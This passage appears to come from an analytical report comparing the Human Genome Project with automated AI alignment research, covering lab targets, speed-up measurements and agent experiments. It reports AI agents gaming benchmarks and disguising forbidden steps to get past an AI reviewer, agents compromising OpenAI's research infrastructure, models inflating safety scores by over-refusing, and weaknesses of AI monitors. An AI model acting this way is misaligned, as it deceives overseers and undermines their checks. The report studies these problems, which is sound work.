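Celera charged firms for its data and restricted what people could do with it. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) found that these terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Celera had sequenced some genes before the HGP did, and its terms applied to those genes until the HGP sequenced them too, which took at most about two years. Other genes were in the public domain from the start. Williams compared how much research and how many diagnostic tests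 followed for each group, and found that the Celera genes did not fully catch up after they became public.

The two groups of genes may have been different to begin with, for example if the HGP's laboratories sequenced the most interesting regions first and left duller genes for Celera. Williams dealt with this partly by following the same genes over time, and found that research on them picked up once they became free to use.

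The result also gives the HGP a better reason for hurrying than prestige. Releasing a gene early either prevented Celera from restricting it or shortened the restriction. If the HGP had kept to its 2005 schedule, some genes might have remained under Celera's restrictions for several years.

Racing can also make the work worse. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. The database includes standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, which let them compare quality. Their paper *Scooped!* found that teams whose rivals published the same structure first received about a fifth fewer citations. A second paper, *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved it. The more important proteins attracted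 more competing teams, and researchers finished them faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists at publicly funded centres whose job was to produce structures and who had less to gain from being first, which suggests that racing was the cause and that important proteins weren't simply harder.

The HGP's draft fits that pattern. As the deadline moved up, the project's leaders accepted a less complete and less accurate product. The finished sequence doesn't fit, because it exceeded its accuracy standard. The HGP measured quality, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because structural biologists measured quality too and still cut corners. The HGP's funders also refused to count bases that fell short of the standard, and they kept paying for three years after the White House ceremony, when everyone could have stopped.

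An alignment programme with a rival might have neither of these protections. If nobody can say what finished work looks like, a competitor can lead a laboratory to announce a result sooner, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is closer to the HGP's draft or to its finished sequence.

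## What laboratories plan and report about AI as a research tool

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an ambitious alignment project that would rely on AI to do much of the research. The goal, according to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

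### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI wanted to first build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person. The company would then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale and work up to aligning superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, summed up the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

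The plan included several ways to check whether the AI researcher was trustworthy. Other AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Automated searches would look for problems in the model's behaviour and internal workings. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, which would let it test its detection methods on cases where it already knew the right answer.

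Success was harder to define. According to a footnote to the announcement, solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. The HGP's auditors could count wrong bases and compare the total with a limit, but nobody can say in advance which arguments will convince a research community or how many of its members have to agree. Researchers may also find a wrong argument convincing.

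OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year plan. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team of about 25 people never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

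So the Superalignment team's plan ended too early to show whether better AI could have made it work. When the team broke up, AI systems were poor research assistants. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer Claude model managed 12-hour tasks. The HGP, too, received less than its planned budget in its early years, but it continued until better machines were available. The Superalignment team depended on a compute budget that one company reassessed every quarter.

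### Targets for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI's current plan is broader. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028 (The Information). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the first goal. The second goal is an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

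OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement doesn't give a required success rate. It does report that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but the definition is loose enough that two companies with equally good systems could honestly disagree about whether they had an intern.

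Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives no comparable date for automating alignment research. *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which people chose an alignment problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude agents then investigated the problem. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as by writing and running code.) The company says that among the things it is least certain about is how alignment gets solved if AI starts building its own successors.

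| Programme | Endpoint | Date | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGP | A sequence with at most one error in 10,000 bases and few gaps | 2005, later 2003 | Laboratories that resequence the DNA |
| Superalignment | The core technical problems of aligning superintelligence solved | July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 | The machine learning and safety community |
| OpenAI's research intern | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction | September 2026 | OpenAI |
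| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | A system that advances AI and alignment research under human supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI names no outside judge |
| Anthropic's automated alignment work | No overall endpoint given | None given | Anthropic, which scored the April experiment |

OpenAI's two targets are tools, whereas the HGP's main target was a product. If OpenAI has an automated AI researcher in March 2028, it will be roughly where the HGP was when its capillary machines arrived, with the work still to do. The company says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That is probably true, but OpenAI could meet the target without using the tool for alignment or solving any particular alignment problem with it.

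### How quickly the tool is improving

AI research has no equivalent of NHGRI's series on the cost of sequencing a DNA base. The closest thing to a long record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

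According to *When AI builds itself*, these results show Claude models' horizons growing from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in a year, which fits Anthropic's estimate that horizons now double roughly every four months. They previously doubled every seven months.

The most recent values are less reliable because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could manage "at least" 16 hours, and said that this was about as much as it could measure without new tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. If it completes most of their longest tasks, they learn only a lower limit. The true value could then be 17 hours or 100, so they can't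 tell whether the trend has sped up or slowed.

A long time horizon is also most useful where failures are easy to spot. A system that fails half the time can still be very useful to programmers if automatic tests catch the failures. An alignment researcher who receives ten plausible arguments, five of them wrong, may be worse off than before without a similar way to find the wrong ones.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, finds a similar change of pace in an index that combines many tests. The best score grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, around the time companies introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Sequencing costs also departed from their earlier trend when a new method arrived, so a forecast for AI in 2028 depends partly on whether another new method arrives before then.

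One of Anthropic's own tests looks more like research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

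Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real AI training, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. The speed-up factor also grows faster than the time saved. A threefold speed-up cuts an hour's run to 20 minutes, which already saves two-thirds of the time, and a 52-fold speed-up cuts it to just over one minute. The comparison between models is still informative, since they all started from the same code. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic check, the two things that alignment research most often lacks.

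### How much of the research AI already does

The companies' other figures describe how their own staff use AI. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

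Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how an eightfold increase in code would affect research. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover more than code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measurements, alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its compute. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

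Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Claude either led or worked closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

The index rose sharply in six months, but it measures who does the work rather than how much gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks and did them as fast as people had, the index would rise by the same amount and research would go no faster. A threshold can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it.

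OpenAI reports a similar rise in use. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than people's total working time. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown greatly. Planning was a tiny part of what the agents did.

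Both companies still leave the choice of what to do next in research mainly to people. Anthropic identified 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest alternatives. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview better in 64 percent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

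| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that Claude completes half the time | 4 minutes, March 2024 | 12 hours, two years later | METR |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code written by Claude | A few percent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic |
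| Agent-workdays per human workday | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, August 2026 | OpenAI |

Every row concerns software or AI research in general, and none gives a separate figure for alignment. AI research at these companies is mostly aimed at making AI more capable. Judging by Anthropic's compute figures, safety work is a small part of its research. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers these shares conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

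### Whether research has doubled its pace

The figures on use would matter less if someone could measure the pace of progress directly. Anthropic has a reason to try, because its safety policy includes a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

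For most of 2026, Anthropic maintained that it hadn't reached the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's argument and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic again reported that its models were below the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

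METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

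METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It estimated very tentatively that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. People still directed the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that staff mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

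The estimate's reliability is debatable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR itself warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The tests also consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks. Much of alignment research is messy in this sense.

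Outsiders can't check the work, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the report harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it means readers have to take the best measurement of the speed-up from AI tools on trust. The HGP's centres, by contrast, had to put their raw data online every 24 hours.

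Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November, made ahead of the company's stock market listing, in which Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that the model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible, but a company that can meet a threshold by forecasting is not using it the way the HGP used its limit on errors.

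Staff estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the typical answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, staff in informal polls were reporting about 12 times as much, though METR considered these polls very weak evidence. When individual staff speed up, the company as a whole speeds up by a smaller factor, and how much smaller is disputed.

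*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes up that dispute. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times what it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a pace of 1.7 times the old rate, which is METR's estimate of AI's contribution, would take a 17-fold gain on Anthropic's assumption and a three- to fourfold gain on Redwood's. Redwood's guess looks closer, since staff reported a 12-fold gain and people tend to overestimate their productivity gains.

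The doubling also surprised experts. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's published estimates had moved from at least 1.5 to 1.7 shortly before METR arrived at 1.9. METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A planner who had used the best forecasts from the start of 2026 would have underestimated the speed-up, but that doesn't mean the next forecasts will also be too low.

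### What a finished piece of research costs

Companies charge for the use of AI models by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. The price of a token, like the price of a raw base, is easy to track but is a poor guide to the cost of a finished result.

OpenAI's figures show how spending on AI tools can rise regardless of their price. Its typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers in the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000 worth a day. Over 230 working days a year, that comes to at least $138,000 for the typical researcher and $1.6 million for one in the top tenth. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but an alignment programme without its own models would have to pay roughly these prices to work in the same way.

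If an AI's attempt at a task costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one success is (*c* + *k*)/*p*. Suppose an attempt costs $20, a researcher's time to check it costs $100, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $240 on average. Halving the price of tokens would reduce this to $220, while halving the checking time would reduce it to $140.

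Cheaper tokens therefore help most where checking the results costs almost nothing, as in Anthropic's training-code test. The company's April alignment experiment provides one of the few cost figures for something closer to a whole research project. Its agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so in sequencing terms it may be closer to a raw read, which still has to be checked and assembled, than to a finished base.

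### A tool that becomes harder to supervise

Laboratories could check a better sequencing machine at least as easily as the one it replaced, by resequencing the same DNA. By contrast, OpenAI warns in *Research acceleration* that AI systems can become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. In 2023 it went further, saying that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.

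Anthropic has found that Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

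The low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor detects bad ones. Anthropic also uses Claude to review Claude's code and to judge whether Claude's sessions succeeded, so the checker may miss the same mistakes as the system it checks. The HGP had a similar problem with repeated reads, which help little if they share the same errors.

Such checks can still be useful. Anthropic went back over past changes to its code and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on its website. It would have missed the rest, even though they were ordinary bugs. Unlike a sequencing machine, an AI system with goals of its own might write alignment research that is wrong in ways it expects a reviewer to miss.

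This makes help from improving AI tools less dependable for alignment than for other uses of AI. A company that wants faster training code can let a better model write it and time the result. An alignment programme has to know whether it can trust the model's research before relying on it, and finding that out is much of the programme's purpose. Superalignment's planners wanted the first AI researcher to be only about as capable as a person for this reason.

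### When the tool stops working for safety reasons

The HGP's new capillary machines performed badly for a few months under heavy use, but nobody had to shut them down for safety reasons. By contrast, on 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

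OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Compute for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent.

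The total amount of work therefore barely changed, but researchers had to do more of it with other models. This would be a small setback for a programme that could use any of several models, but far more serious for a moonshot that required the newest one, which is the most likely to trigger new restrictions. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work again if it finds a system that it can't sufficiently safeguard.

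Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown would give alignment researchers more time before they had to align more capable models, but their AI assistants would also improve more slowly. Faster sequencing machines hurried the HGP by making Celera possible, but finishing the genome late would not have been dangerous. With AI, Rodriguez points out, each faster round of development leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

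## What experiments show when AI does alignment research

The companies' figures on AI use mostly cover work other than alignment research, but several experiments in 2026 measured how well AI agents solve alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known faults of AI models. For each fault, the agents had to find a way to train it out of a small, openly available model.

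| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised, for instance as role-play |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or other data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
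| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

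First, four agents surveyed the research literature on a fault. Then five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours looking for remedies. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its reasoning afterwards. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate program, which scored it and posted the score for all five agents to see.

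Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. If the untrained model scores *b* and the trained one scores *s*, training has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap between *b* and a perfect score of 1. Going from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root, so that a method couldn't score well overall by doing well on just one. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third gives 54 percent as an ordinary average but only 19 percent as a geometric mean.

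Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst moment from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so this result depends on a single model's scenarios and ratings.

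The remedies' effect on general ability is less clear. Every method had to pass a check on knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, but the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, which probably isn't chance, though any one of the drops could be.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The experimenters implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

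Anthropic does not treat the comparison between the agents and the human researchers as a direct contest, because the humans submitted written plans and could not revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, so some of their lead is luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. That is a poor result for experienced researchers, but less surprising for first attempts they could not debug. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

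Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60 to 70 percent.

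The two best methods for reducing deception also shared a principle, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it would without pressure. A small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but name another city if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing answer. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements rather than simply contradict people.

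The agents probably won more through the number of their attempts than the quality of their ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For faults like these, researchers seem to have had plenty of reasonable ideas but not enough time to test them all.

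Testing ideas this way is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single eight-hour proposal cost $1,200. But people still had to prepare the tests. For each candidate benchmark, the experimenters read about 25 examples and 25 model answers to check that it measured the right thing.

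### Where higher scores stopped helping

That preparation mattered, because the agents improved whatever the experimenters chose to score. In one trial, a team of agents working on prompt injection was given a single benchmark to improve. It closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and on a third its model did worse than the untrained one. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each given a different benchmark, also raised their scores on it but barely changed their scores on the other benchmarks.

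A model can also get a higher safety score by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using a combined score for ten kinds of harmful behaviour. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. The agents would have delivered another version that scored 48.0 if an additional check had not rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

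Even legitimate gains on the benchmarks didn't always carry over to the audits. For two faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from four points on the leaderboard and audited each one 100 times with Petri, where lower scores are better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-leaderboard methods already provided nearly all the benefit. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per fault are too few to tell a plateau from slow improvement, and such small models may have had little room left to improve.

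The agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues reported confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some disguised a forbidden step to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the cheating ended up in the reported results. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so 2.4 percent is a minimum.

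In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a remedy worked. They later dropped that phrase and limited the title to well-characterised failures. This was an improvement, because fallible people had chosen the benchmarks, and a different choice could have made the agents' work useless.

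### A weaker model training a stronger one

In most of these tests a strong model improved a much weaker one, but a company that wanted AI to align its own successors would need weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only a little of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

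Anthropic calls the winning set of examples roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, which only had to do well on this one audit and could check its score after every attempt. A company training a model for release has to worry about many things the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

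Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced the earlier experiment from April, which cost about $18,000 and addressed a more basic version of the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when its only teacher is weaker, as might happen if people had to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, which judged which of two chat replies was better and was often wrong. The student had four billion parameters and had to learn from those judgements without copying the mistakes.

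Wen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered. The score is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

This comparison is fairer than the one with the 28 written proposals because the human researchers could revise their work. It is still unequal, because nine agents worked at once and could request unlimited scores.

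The agents' methods didn't transfer reliably. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. A third attempt, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly. They may be right, but anyone who wanted to use the agents' results would face the same difficulty in applying them.

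Some of the agents' discoveries were tricks that had nothing to do with weak teachers. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models made more mistakes. Limiting how often the agents could ask for a score stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten requests in hundreds of hours of work.

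In a smaller project, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than fixed methods did. A computer can test for these faults, too.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question, about safety, was whether people can measure and control an AI model's personality by changing its parameters directly. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and additional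 computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

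The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few warning signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". In the study of personality, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

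The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. More money for model use would probably not have helped, because they left much of their budget unspent.

This evidence is thin because it comes from two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the software was to blame, they repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw many of the same mistakes. This time the agent used up its $3,000 in a little over two days.

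Research can also be useful without meeting the high standard of a conference paper. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, including that training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned AI didn't make it misbehave more widely.

### Whether results get worse as judging gets harder

The table arranges the tasks by how people can judge the result, starting with the easiest.

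| Task | Judge | Result | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce one of ten faults | Automatic scores on three to five benchmarks | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Some improvement on an unseen benchmark for all ten |
| Train a strong model with a weak teacher | Automatic score on chat replies | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% for two human researchers | Mixed on other subjects, no clear gain in production |
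| Reduce ten faults at once in an early Claude Opus 4.8 | An AI auditor and judge | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released version | The agent had optimised for the same audit |
| Answer two open research questions | Experts who had studied the same questions | Both papers rejected | A second AI model made similar mistakes |
| Decide whether a new AI system is safe | No agreed test | No experiment | |

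The results get worse towards the bottom, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Agents that were scored automatically could make 150 attempts and submit the best, while those in Kirgis's study each produced a single paper. The standard also rose from beating an untrained model to writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. A fair test would give agents the same question twice, once with a score to improve and once without. None of these experiments did that.

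Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether gains shrink under stricter evaluation. They audited methods from different points on the leaderboard, which let them compare benchmark scores with audit results for the same work. Benchmark scores kept rising after the audit results had nearly stopped improving. This fits the idea that stricter evaluation shows smaller gains, but the audit covered only two faults, and both evaluations were automated.

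### The argument over checking

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could do large amounts of alignment research and still leave people with false confidence. Their argument applies even if every agent is doing its best, and sabotage by agents is not their main worry.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future AI system is fuzzy, and people often judge such questions wrongly. Alignment researchers can't avoid these questions, because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test,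 and judge how much they can infer from it.

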